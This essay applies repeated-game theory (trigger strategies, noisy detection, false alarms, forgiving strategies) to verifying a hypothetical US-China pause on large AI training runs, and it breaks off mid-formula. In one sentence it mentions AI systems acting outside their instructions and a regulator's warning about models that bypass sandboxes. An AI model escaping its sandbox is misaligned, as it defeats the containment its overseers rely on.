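# Imperfect monitoring and the value of verifying AI restraint

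## Restraint that rivals cannot fully observe

Imperfect monitoring is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes players who have made an agreement and must judge from incomplete or unreliable evidence whether the others are keeping it. Members of a price-fixing cartel face this problem, as do states that have signed an arms control treaty. Proposals to restrain AI development raise it too.

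Suppose the United States and China agree to pause the training of AI systems above a set amount of computation, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations in one training run. In training, a developer runs data through a model on thousands of specialised chips. Both governments prefer the pause to a race, but neither can watch every chip on the other's territory. The United States can estimate how many chips Chinese firms have bought, photograph data centres from orbit, intercept messages and perhaps send inspectors to the sites that China declares. Little of this shows directly what a particular chip is computing. A data centre that draws 200 megawatts might be used to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or train a forbidden model, and a hidden one might leave no trace in the evidence. China has the same difficulty monitoring American laboratories.

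Monitoring means gathering evidence about compliance. Verification then means judging compliance from that evidence, including whatever access the inspected side grants. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) see verification as a way for each country to pursue a shared safety commitment with more confidence that the other is keeping it.

No pact of this kind existed in early December 2026. On November 30 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law that would put a speed limit on using AI to build its own successors but rejected a full pause, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, a rival company, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*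 (2026). Governments had done less. The United States and China agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The US treasury secretary said afterwards that the two leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. No written statement included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

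### The game played once

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of two parties who both gain from cooperating but would each gain more by cheating. In the AI version, each country chooses whether to restrain its development or advance for one period, without knowing what the other has done. Each country has four possible payoffs. Mutual restraint gives it C = 2.5. A secret or unanswered breakout, in which it advances while its rival holds back, gives it T = 3.2. A race in which both advance gives it R = 1.0, and restraint while the rival advances gives it S = 0.6. The numbers are illustrative and their unit is arbitrary, since only their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them affect the results below.

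| | China restrains | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | US 2.5 (C), China 2.5 (C) | US 0.6 (S), China 3.2 (T) |
| **United States advances** | US 3.2 (T), China 0.6 (S) | US 1.0 (R), China 1.0 (R) |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by showing restraint too. If China advances, the United States gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by showing restraint. The United States does better by advancing whatever China does, so game theorists say that advancing dominates. China faces the same numbers. Both therefore advance and each gets 1.0, although each could have had 2.5 if both had shown restraint.

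A promise made beforehand does not change the payoffs in the table. Better satellites do not change them either if the game ends after one round, because a government that discovered a violation afterwards would have no chance to respond. Slowing down alone lowers a government's payoff from 1.0 to 0.6. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for general readers, also uses game theory to show why a unilateral slowdown fails.

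The real rivalry may not have this order of payoffs, because putting C above R is an assumption about what governments want. Trump has at times spoken as if he ranks R higher. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. A government that expects to win the race may prefer to race, and then there is no bargain for monitoring to protect. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump has also said he and Xi both want regulations, so his ranking is unclear.

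China's ranking is uncertain for a different reason. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Amodei's first essay on pacing AI, in September, paired a slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. He thought Beijing would probably weigh the harm to its competitive position along with the safety benefit. A pause that preserves the leader's advantage is worth less to the country that is behind, and a table with the same C for both sides cannot show this difference.

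The value of S also matters, because the only reason to advance against a rival that advances is that R exceeds S by 0.4. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would reduce the American lead less than many people think. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely, learning from released models and borrowing proven methods. An American slowdown would leave them less to learn from and borrow. If this raised S above R for the United States, advancing would no longer dominate, because restraint would be the better reply even to a China that kept advancing. The argument applies only to the leader. China would not benefit in this way if it held back alone, and the rest of the analysis keeps S below R for both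 countries.

### Repetition with perfect information

Each government decides every year whether to keep the pause, and the prospect of losing later years of mutual restraint can deter it from cheating. Suppose first that each side learns without error, at the end of every period, what the other did. Each adopts a trigger strategy, cooperating until an alarm and then punishing the other side, either for a set time or permanently. Here the punishment is permanent, so after a single violation both countries race in every later period.

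How much this threat matters to a player depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that the player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With yearly periods and δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and the same payoff the year after counts as 0.81. The discount factor can also include the chance that there will be no next period. If a government discounts by 0.95 from impatience alone and sees a 10% chance each year that the rivalry will end, its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

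A country that keeps the pause for ever collects C in each period:

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

A country that breaks it collects T once and R from then on:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR / (1 − δ)

Keeping the pause is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and collecting the terms in δ gives the perfect-monitoring condition:

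δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 0.32

The numerator is what a cheat gains in the period of cheating, and the denominator is how far its payoff then falls, from the unanswered breakout to the race. At δ = 0.9 the pause is worth 25 and cheating 12.2, so keeping the pause is clearly better. At δ = 0.2 the pause is worth about 3.13 and cheating 3.45, so the agreement collapses at the start. Delaying the violation does not help the cheat, because it faces the same comparison every year.

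The threat of an endless race is credible, even though it hurts the punisher too, because racing is the best reply to a rival that is racing (1.0 against 0.6 for restraint). No harsher punishment could sustain restraint between less patient countries, because a country can always secure at least 1.0 by advancing, whatever its rival does.

A threshold of 0.32 is easy to meet. A government falls short of it only if it cares less than a third as much about next year as about this one. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the threshold would be 7.5 / 9, or 0.83. If the race were less harmful, with R at 2.0 and the other values unchanged, it would be 0.58, because a milder race is a milder punishment. S does not appear in the formula because a government deciding whether to cheat does not weigh the victim's loss in the period of the violation.

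The result also depends on neither government knowing which period will be the last. If both know that the pause expires in December 2030, neither has any future cooperation to lose by advancing in the final period, so both will advance. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date avoids this problem, provided that δ, adjusted for the chance that the pause ends, stays above the threshold.

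Breakout, a secret or sudden advance meant to gain a decisive lead before the rival can respond, is a more serious problem. The derivation above assumes that the cheater earns T for only one period, after which the rival catches up in a race. If the lead were permanent, the cheater would earn T in every period, and T / (1 − δ) is larger than C / (1 − δ) at every value of δ. No degree of patience would then sustain the agreement, because the rival could no longer punish the violator.

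Permanent restraint is one of many outcomes that patient rivals can sustain. Folk theorems apply to games that players repeat with no known end. They show that if the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than it could guarantee itself if the others did their worst. A pattern is sustained when no player gains by departing from it alone. In this game, each country can guarantee itself 1.0. Mutual restraint gives both countries more than that, but so do less attractive arrangements. For example, if the United States advances in one period out of four while China shows restraint throughout, the American average is about 2.68 and the Chinese average is about 2.03. A sufficiently patient China would accept this rather than race forever. Endless racing is also an equilibrium, so a folk theorem shows that restraint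 is possible among patient rivals but does not predict that they will achieve it.

### Signals, errors and delay

All of this assumed what game theorists call perfect monitoring, in which each government sees everything the other has done. Tamper-proof meters on every chip in both countries, with readings open to both governments, would come close. Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal, such as a monthly reading published by a joint inspectorate. The reading might be wrong, but Washington and Beijing would each know exactly what the other had seen. Under private monitoring, each player sees a noisy signal that the others do not, as when each side relies on its own satellites and informants.

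The difference between public and private signals matters most when one side has to punish the other. Both governments can see a public signal of a possible violation, and they know what response they agreed on. If the signals are private, the United States might start racing because of a photograph that China has never seen. China, if it had complied throughout, would then see the United States as the first to violate the agreement.

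A noisy signal can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a country that has complied. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a violation produces an alarm within one period, so a single period's violation goes undetected with probability 1 − p. The false-alarm probability, q, is the chance that full compliance produces an alarm in the same length of time. Monitoring is perfect when p = 1 and q = 0.

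If the monthly probability of a false alarm, q, is 0.05 and the months are independent, a country that honours the pause all year still has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Governments can lower q by requiring stronger evidence before they call something an alarm, but this also lowers p, the probability of detecting a violation. Analysts who treat every unexplained 20-megawatt load as suspect will catch more hidden training runs than analysts who wait for 100 megawatts, but they will also wrongly accuse more innocent facilities, such as weather centres.

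Some advocates think p could be very high. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It likens a secret training run to a plane trying to take off without air traffic control noticing. This analogy is not a measurement, and it fits best at sites where inspectors are already present.

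Time to detection is the interval between the start of a violation and the alarm. If the chance of an alarm is the same every month and the months are independent, the average wait is 1/p months. With p = 0.25 that is four months, and in about 32% of cases the violation is still undiscovered after four. Assuming independence makes inspection look more effective than it is, because a hidden site that satellites missed in March was probably missed for a reason that still holds in April. Some violations will therefore be found quickly and others hardly ever. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the response window, the time after a violation begins during which discovery still allows an effective answer. Four months is quick if a secret programme needs two years to produce a decisive lead, but if it needs ten weeks, the alarm will usually come too late to help.

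Missed violations and false alarms are errors of perception, in which the signal about what the other side did is wrong. In an error of execution, the signal is right, but the government did not intend the act. A laboratory might miscount its operations and exceed the limit, or a company might start a large run without telling the ministry. AI systems might also act outside their instructions. Zhao told The Indian Express that China's cyberspace regulator called on September 1 for vigilance over models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments that developers use to confine them.

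Errors of execution and false alarms leave the governments knowing different things. After an error of execution, the country at fault can understand its rival's complaint, discover what happened, admit it and accept a penalty. After a false alarm, the accused country knows that it complied and sees its rival punishing it for nothing. Better sensors help only with false alarms. They don't stop laboratories from overshooting, and they make the rival more likely to notice when one does.

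## Shared but noisy evidence of cheating in repeated games

Economists studied public but unreliable signals in cartels long before anyone proposed a pause in AI development.

### Price wars without cheating

Cartel members keep prices high by limiting output, but each would profit from secretly producing more than its share. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) asked how a cartel could police itself when its members cannot see one another's output. In earlier models, demand was certain, so a fall in price proved that someone had cheated. The threat of punishment therefore deterred all cheating, and nobody had to carry it out.

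Green and Porter added random changes in demand that no firm observes directly. Each firm knows its own output, and all of them see the market price, which depends on total output and on demand. A low price could therefore mean that a rival overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms agree on a trigger price. While the price stays at or above the trigger, each firm produces its restricted share. If the price falls below it, all of them switch for a fixed time to the Cournot output, the amount each would choose without a cartel, given what the others produce. Then they return to their restricted shares.

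A firm that overproduces earns more in that period but makes a price war more likely. At the agreed output, the profit from producing slightly more must equal the expected loss from the added risk of a price war. Under the best agreement of this kind, firms accept less profit in normal times than a full monopoly would earn, because this reduces the temptation to cheat, so fewer or shorter price wars are enough to deter it.

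In this equilibrium "no firm ever defects from the cartel", as Green and Porter put it. Every firm can work out that its rivals have no reason to overproduce, so it can infer that a low price was caused by weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway. If they forgave low prices whenever they believed that everyone had complied, overproduction would carry no penalty and complying would no longer be the best choice. During the price war, no firm gains by being the only one to leave it, because the Cournot output is the best reply to rivals who are also producing it.

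Green and Porter give the example of an industry whose trade association publishes prices weekly. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, there will be about one price war a year. These price wars hold the cartel together, though an outsider might conclude that it keeps collapsing. Economists have since tested this idea on the records of real cartels.

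Governments would find such a rule harder to follow than firms do. After a false alarm, the United States and China would have to start racing even though each believed the other had complied. Both would gain by agreeing to overlook the alarm. But if each expected the other to overlook alarms, the alarms would no longer deter cheating.

### The condition for permanent punishment

The same reasoning gives an exact condition for the AI pause. Suppose a joint inspectorate publishes one reading a year, so p and q are yearly probabilities. Both countries keep the pause until the first alarm, then race forever. Shorter punishments change some of the results, but permanent punishment is the easiest to calculate.

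Let V be the total discounted value to one country of a pause that is still in force, and let W = R / (1 − δ) be the value of endless racing. A country that complies receives C this year. Next year the pause continues with probability 1 − q and gives way to the race with probability q:

V = C + δ[(1 − q)V + qW]

Endless racing is worth R this year plus the same race from next year on, so W = R + δW. Subtracting this from the equation for V gives:

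V − W = (C − R) + δ(1 − q)(V − W)

V − W = (C − R) / (1 − δ(1 − q))

A country loses V − W when an alarm ends the pause. Green and Porter's equation for the value of a cartel has the same form if their price wars last forever.

A country that cheats for one year receives T instead of C, but it raises the chance of an alarm from q to p. Complying is at least as good when:

C + δ[(1 − q)V + qW] ≥ T + δ[(1 − p)V + pW]

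Collecting terms gives δ(p − q)(V − W) ≥ T − C. The left side is the expected future loss from the extra risk of an alarm, and the right side is the immediate gain from cheating. Substituting for V − W gives the condition:

δ(p − q)(C − R) / (1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ T − C

If cheating for one year while the pause is in force brings no net gain, cheating for longer doesn't either, so it is enough to check a single year. With p = 1 and q = 0, the condition reduces to the perfect-monitoring threshold of 0.32 for δ.

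With δ = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the loss from an alarm, V − W, is 1.5 / 0.0975, or about 15.4. The condition becomes 0.95 × (p − 0.05) × 15.4 ≥ 0.7, which holds when p is at least 0.098. An inspectorate with only about a 10% chance of catching a violation each year is therefore enough to deter it, because the cheat risks losing many years of mutual restraint for one year's gain.

Even when the pause deters cheating, false alarms can reduce its value. At p = 0.5, the left side of the condition is more than nine times the right, but the pause is worth a discounted average of about 1.77 a year to each country, compared with 2.5 under perfect monitoring. The whole loss comes from false alarms, which end the pause after twenty years on average, and the countries race from then on.

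| False-alarm probability per year (q) | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating (p) | Average value of the pause per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.50 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.26 |
| 5% | 9.8% | 1.77 |
| 10% | 17.1% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 31.8% | 1.31 |

*All rows use δ = 0.95 and the payoffs C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0.*

The value in the last column does not depend on p, because nobody cheats. Raising p from 10% to 50% leaves the pause worth 1.77 if q stays the same. Better sensors help when the governments use them to demand stronger evidence before calling an alarm. If this reduced p from 50% to 30% and q from 5% to 1%, the pause would still deter cheating and its value would rise to 2.26.

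### What patience cannot replace

The condition can also be written as a minimum for p:

p ≥ q × [1 + (T − C)/(C − R)] + [(T − C)/(C − R)] × (1 − δ)/δ

With q = 0.05 and δ = 0.95 the first term is 0.073 and the second is 0.025. Greater patience reduces only the second term, which vanishes as δ approaches 1. What remains is a requirement on the evidence alone:

p/q ≥ 1 + (T − C)/(C − R) ≈ 1.47

Under this strategy, an alarm must be at least 1.47 times as likely after cheating as after compliance, and no amount of patience can make up for a lower ratio. An inspectorate that raises an alarm after 50% of violations and 40% of compliant years has a ratio of 1.25, so it cannot sustain the pause. One that raises an alarm after 2% of violations and 1% of compliant years misses nearly every violation, but its alarms are better evidence of cheating. Its ratio is 2, so it can sustain the pause if δ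 is at least 0.989.

Patience has this limit because false alarms also threaten the future that a patient country values. With q = 0.05, the two countries can expect only about twenty years of mutual restraint, however patient they are, and each of those years is worth 1.5 more than a year of racing. A country can therefore lose at most about 30 from an alarm. The average value of the pause falls as patience grows, from 1.77 at δ = 0.95 to 1.25 at δ = 0.99, because a patient country gives more weight to the race that eventually follows.

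### Future payoffs and the question of who cheated

Permanent racing is only one way to respond to an alarm. Two papers by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986) and *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), developed a method for studying all the possible responses. The method uses continuation values, the average payoffs players can expect from the next period on. A strategy rewards a player with a high continuation value or punishes it with a low one. However complicated the strategy is, it affects today's choice only through the continuation value that follows each possible signal.

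Promised rewards and punishments must be credible. The 1990 paper dealt with this through self-generating sets of payoffs. A set is self-generating if players can obtain every payoff in it by combining a current action with continuation values from the same set, and no player gains by choosing a different current action. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff.

Permanent punishment is a simple example, where the set contains only 1.77 and 1.0 for each country. The value 1.77 comes from restraint today, followed by 1.77 if there is no alarm and 1.0 if there is one: 0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × (0.95 × 1.77 + 0.05 × 1.0) ≈ 1.77. The 1.0 comes from racing today and 1.0 afterwards. Cheating at p = 0.5 would yield only 0.05 × 3.2 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 1.77 + 0.5 × 1.0) ≈ 1.48.

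The 1986 paper found that the best symmetric cartel equilibrium also uses only two continuation values. After each price, the firms either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one. To deter cheating, a milder punishment would have to be triggered by a wider range of prices, which would generally be worse at distinguishing cheating from bad luck. If an AI inspectorate could choose its standard of evidence, severe responses to very strong evidence would, by the same logic, be better than mild responses to weak evidence.

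With a fixed alarm, however, permanent racing is much more severe than it needs to be. At p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, an alarm would deter cheating if it lowered each country's continuation value by 0.08, whereas permanent racing lowers it by 0.77. A milder penalty makes the pause worth more, but false alarms still reduce its value. If an alarm penalises both countries equally, keeping the pause between alarms is worth at most C − (T − C)/(p/q − 1), or about 2.42. This limit does not depend on δ because smaller penalties can deter more patient countries, but those countries also give more weight to the penalties that follow false alarms.

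*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which a folk theorem still holds with noisy public signals, so that sufficiently patient players can avoid this loss. The central condition is that signals help identify who cheated, so no deviation by one player may produce the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by another. Each deviation must also change those probabilities from what they would be under compliance, since otherwise a player could cheat without affecting the evidence.

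A single alarm that is equally likely to go off whichever country cheats does not meet the central condition at mutual restraint. An example would be a worldwide count showing that 50,000 chips are missing but not who has them. Similarly, the firms in Green and Porter's model cannot tell from a low price which firm overproduced, and they have no way to punish one firm separately, so every price war hurts all of them.

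Evidence that points to one country allows a response with a smaller joint loss. Mutual restraint gives the two countries 5.0 a year between them, and racing gives them 2.0. Suppose an alarm at a Chinese site led instead to the unequal arrangement described earlier, in which the United States advances in one year out of four while China keeps the pause. The joint total would then be 4.7. China would still be worse off after the alarm, but much of what it lost would go to the United States instead of being wasted in a race. Patient players need only small penalties of this kind, so they can come close to full cooperation. Inspections of declared sites would help because each site belongs to a known country.

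### How much patience weak evidence requires

The folk theorem holds the quality of monitoring fixed and assumes that players are as patient as necessary. Governments have limited patience, so the useful question is how much patience a given quality of evidence requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that applies to every equilibrium, whatever strategies the players use:

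gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance]

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For an alarm that sounds with probability p after cheating and q after compliance, it equals (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)). At q = 0.05, it is about 4.3 when p = 0.5 but only 0.05 when p = 0.1. Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies over the course of the equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every signal possible after cheating is also possible after compliance, so an alarm cannot prove that a player cheated.

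If the countries never stopped cooperating, their payoffs would not vary, so the right side would be zero and nothing would deter a profitable deviation. Cooperation must therefore sometimes break down even when nobody cheats. Green and Porter found this for trigger-price strategies, and the bound extends it to every other strategy.

The bound also limits how much the countries can cooperate. Suppose that they always either restrain together or race together, and that δ = 0.95 and q = 0.05. With p = 0.1, they must race at least 22% of the time, with later years given less weight. With p = 0.06, no such equilibrium can include any restraint unless δ is above about 0.99. Meeting these minimum requirements does not guarantee that a suitable strategy exists.

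Detectability depends on the square of p − q, so halving that gap while q stays the same cuts detectability to a quarter. To keep the same limit on incentives, δ/(1 − δ) must then be four times as large. If δ was 0.95, it must rise to about 0.987.

Changing who receives the evidence does not relax the bound. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved the bound for a game in which a neutral mediator sees every signal and privately recommends an action to each player. A joint agency that pooled American and Chinese intelligence could know more than either country alone, but it would still face the bound set by the combined evidence.

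They also proved a partial converse. Cooperation is possible when detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, each player's action produces its own independent public signal, and no signal is too rare. The gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions is wide. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma with very short periods, coming within 0.1 of the full cooperative payoff of 1 requires detectability of at least 2(1 − δ), but their proof guarantees this only when detectability is about 339(1 − δ). The theorem shows how patience and evidence trade off, but it does not give a precise standard for a treaty.

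Cooperation is harder to sustain among more participants if the evidence does not grow with their number. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) showed that cooperation is impossible when the information that monitoring can carry per player is much smaller than the discount rate. Their result assumes that independent noise affects each player. The result suggests that a single global estimate of computing would be a weaker basis for a pact among twenty countries than between two.

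### Statistical tests as triggers

The calculations so far treat each year's alarm separately, but a real inspectorate would keep its records and look for patterns. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who accumulate evidence with a statistical test and punish permanently once it indicates cheating. The paper cites anti-doping programmes, which follow an athlete's biological measurements over time and impose sanctions when clean behaviour becomes sufficiently unlikely.

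The players in this model agree to choose their actions at random with set probabilities. They see one another's actions but not the probabilities behind them, like someone watching coin tosses without knowing whether the coin is fair. This is a narrower kind of noise than a satellite's failure to find a data centre, but deciding when suspicious results justify punishment is a similar problem in both cases.

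After every round, one of their tests compares how well a player's record fits the agreed probabilities with how well it fits probabilities estimated from the player's earlier actions. The ratio starts at 1 and tends to grow if the player departs from the agreement. With two players and a 5% limit on the chance of false punishment, a ratio of 40 triggers punishment. The limit covers the whole game, however long it lasts. By contrast, an alarm with a fixed 5% chance of error each year is certain to sound falsely at some point if it runs indefinitely.

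Stricter protection against false punishment makes detection slower. Capitaine and colleagues show that slower detection requires more patience, because the cheat enjoys its gain for longer. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, their condition in the notation used here is approximately:

δ^τ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) ≈ 0.32

Here τ is the expected number of periods before detection. When τ = 1, this is the condition for perfect monitoring. At δ = 0.95, the pause could hold even if detection took about 22 years on average.

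A serious weakness of this test is that the theorem covers only cheats who keep to the same probabilities from the start. Because the test uses the whole record, a country could comply for years and then cheat while its good record delayed detection. The second test avoids this by judging equal-length batches of the game separately, so compliance in earlier batches cannot hide later cheating. It works against any pattern of deviation, but it gives up the limit on false punishment. If the agreed actions are genuinely random and the test is reasonably strict, players who comply will eventually punish one another with probability one. Capitaine and colleagues point out that this usually happens late enough to have little effect on total payoffs.

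Both tests may need far more data than yearly readings could provide. For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1, the batch length in the theorem is about 1.1 million rounds. That is long enough for the proof to work, but may be much longer than necessary. Still, the method suits frequent measurements, such as automatic readings from chips, better than annual inspections.

### If cheating changes the game

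A detection time of 22 years is too long for an AI pause. The formula allows it because the cheat earns 3.2 in each of those years and then returns to an ordinary race worth 1.0. All the models in this section assume the same game continues after a deviation. Green and Porter explicitly require an industry that is stable over time. A firm that overproduces for several months may make a large profit, but its rivals can still start a price war that hurts it as much as it would have before.

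This is the assumption that fits AI least well. A country that cheats successfully may gain systems that speed up its research or weaken its rival's ability to respond, and the later race would then be worth more than 1.0 to it. Suppose that detection is certain within a year, while false alarms still have a probability of 5% and δ is still 0.95. Complying is then worth 1.77 a year. A country that cheats receives 3.2 in the first year and the race payoff in each year after that. If its head start raised that payoff from 1.0 to 1.7, cheating would be worth about 1.78 a year, so even certain detection would not deter it.

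## False alarms, forgiveness and the length of punishment

With δ = 0.95, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, a country that cheats for one year gains 0.7 but, under the threat of permanent racing, faces an expected future loss of about 6.6. That loss is larger than deterrence requires, so a shorter race could still deter cheating while preserving more years of restraint.

### Shortening the race

Suppose an alarm starts a race that lasts exactly L years, after which both countries return to the pause. Nobody counts alarms during the race, so neither country can lengthen or shorten it. As before, V is the value of a pause in force and W that of endless racing. A race of L years followed by the pause is worth W + δ^L(V − W), so an alarm costs each country:

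V − [W + δ^L(V − W)] = (1 − δ^L)(V − W)

A complying country receives C this year and runs the risk q of paying that cost next year:

V = C + δ[V − q(1 − δ^L)(V − W)]

Subtracting W = R + δW gives:

V − W = (C − R) / (1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^L))

Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from q to p, so complying is at least as good when:

δ(p − q)(1 − δ^L)(V − W) ≥ T − C

As L grows, δ^L approaches zero and the condition becomes the one for permanent punishment. With L = 1, V − W is about 28.6 and the left side is 0.61, less than the 0.7 that a cheat gains, so one year is too short. With L = 2, the left side is 1.14, so two years are enough. The average value of the pause is R + (1 − δ)(V − W), or about 2.37 a year, compared with 1.77 under permanent punishment.

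| Length of the race after an alarm | Expected future loss from one year of cheating | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating (p) | Average value of the pause per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.61 | 56.5% | 2.43 |
| 2 years | 1.14 | 32.5% | 2.37 |
| 5 years | 2.39 | 18.2% | 2.23 |
| 10 years | 3.73 | 13.5% | 2.09 |
| Permanent | 6.58 | 9.8% | 1.77 |

*All rows use δ = 0.95 and q = 0.05. The expected loss assumes p = 0.5, and the last column assumes that both countries comply.*

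The principle is to use the least punishment that deters. Better detection is then valuable because it allows a shorter punishment, whereas raising p at a fixed q added nothing when punishment was permanent. If p rose from 50% to 60%, the countries could cut the race from two years to one, and the pause would be worth 2.43.

The shortest race that deters a breakout leaves little room for misjudging the rival, however. If a breakout were worth 4.0 to China instead of 3.2, deterring it would take three years of racing instead of two. Weak penalties suit agreements that require small sacrifices. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom challenged the optimistic reading of studies that found good compliance with international agreements despite little attention to enforcement. States may comply easily with a treaty that requires only what they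 would have done anyway, but a pause in AI training would require much more.

Permanent retaliation has also done badly in tournaments between computer programs. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod 2000) reports that a program that never forgave came 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second. It scored worst of the 39 programs in the second tournament that were never the first to defect. Some opponents defected occasionally to test the response, and it then punished them for the rest of the game. It could not announce its threat beforehand, as a treaty could, but an announcement would not have protected it from false alarms.

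### How one error echoes

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it punishes a single defection for only one round. But when two tit-for-tat players meet, a single defection may lead them to keep punishing each other indefinitely.

Suppose the United States and China both follow tit-for-tat, and an American laboratory exceeds the limit by mistake. The next year, China advances in reply while the United States, copying China's earlier restraint, holds back. The year after that, the United States advances in reply and China holds back. They alternate this way until another error interrupts them. Each country's yearly payoff switches between 3.2 and 0.6, an average of 1.9, although neither meant to break the pause.

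Further errors can restore cooperation or turn the alternation into a race. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, reports that slight noise cuts the rate at which two tit-for-tat players cooperate from 100% to 50%. If errors turn restraint into an advance as often as the reverse, the players spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, and each earns about 1.83. One-sided errors are worse, because two governments playing tit-for-tat end up racing permanently if they sometimes mistake restraint for cheating but never cheating for restraint.

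In 1983, a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union and Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Wu and Axelrod used the incident as an example of an error with echoes because a short, sharp rise in Cold War tension followed, according to *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002).

### Generosity, contrition and patience with evidence

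A generous tit-for-tat player forgives some defections at random. The player always shows restraint after the rival does, and shows it with probability g after the rival advances. A higher g ends cycles of retaliation sooner, but g must be low enough that the rival still prefers to comply.

A rival that advances once gains T − C. With probability 1 − g it then suffers one retaliation, which costs it C − S. The advance does not pay if (1 − g)(C − S) ≥ T − C. A rival that always advances earns T when the other player forgives it and R otherwise, so its average of R + g(T − R) must not exceed C. For very patient players and rare errors, the highest safe generosity is therefore:

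g = min{1 − (T − C)/(C − S), (C − R)/(T − R)} = min{0.63, 0.68} = 0.63

Per Molander analysed this kind of generosity in 1985. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that generous tit-for-tat, rather than the strict version, eventually prevails in an evolving population whose members make random errors, as the philosopher Patrick Grim recounts. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives a forgiveness rate of one third. An error then sets off two retaliations on average, compared with nine if players forgive only 10% of defections.

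Generosity works whether the original error was in execution or perception, because the forgiving player doesn't need to know what went wrong. But it depends on good detection. If the United States notices only half of China's violations and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the safe value of g falls from 0.63 to roughly 0.15. A government that misses many violations can safely forgive fewer of those it detects.

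Contrition deals with a player's own mistakes. It rests on the idea of standing, which Robert Sugden introduced and Robert Boyd developed. Both players begin in good standing. A player loses it by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. A player using contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. After the American laboratory's overrun, the United States is in bad standing, so China may advance for a year without losing its own good standing. The United States accepts this and keeps the pause, which returns it to good standing. Both countries restrain themselves the following year, so the episode ends after one retaliation.

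Contrition fails when the players disagree about who is at fault. If China wrongly believes that the United States cheated, it retaliates and considers itself still in good standing. The United States knows it complied, so it regards the retaliation as an unprovoked violation and retaliates in turn. Contrition therefore repairs errors of execution if both sides see them correctly, but false alarms can still start a feud.

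Waiting for repeated evidence reduces the risk of retaliating over a false alarm. The simplest version, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row. If false alarms are independent and each has a 5% chance, the chance that two given readings are both false alarms is 0.25%. Cheating has a 50% chance of raising an alarm in one year and a 25% chance of raising alarms in both of two years, so a double alarm is much better evidence of cheating than a single one. Waiting does not help when an error has a lasting cause, such as a heavy electrical load at a weather centre that may raise the same false alarm every month.

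Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed a strategy that uses the whole record. Let N be the number of periods in which a player cooperated and A the number in which the rival then appeared to defect. With q as the error rate, the strategy calculates:

z = (A − qN) / max{1, √(q(1 − q)N)}

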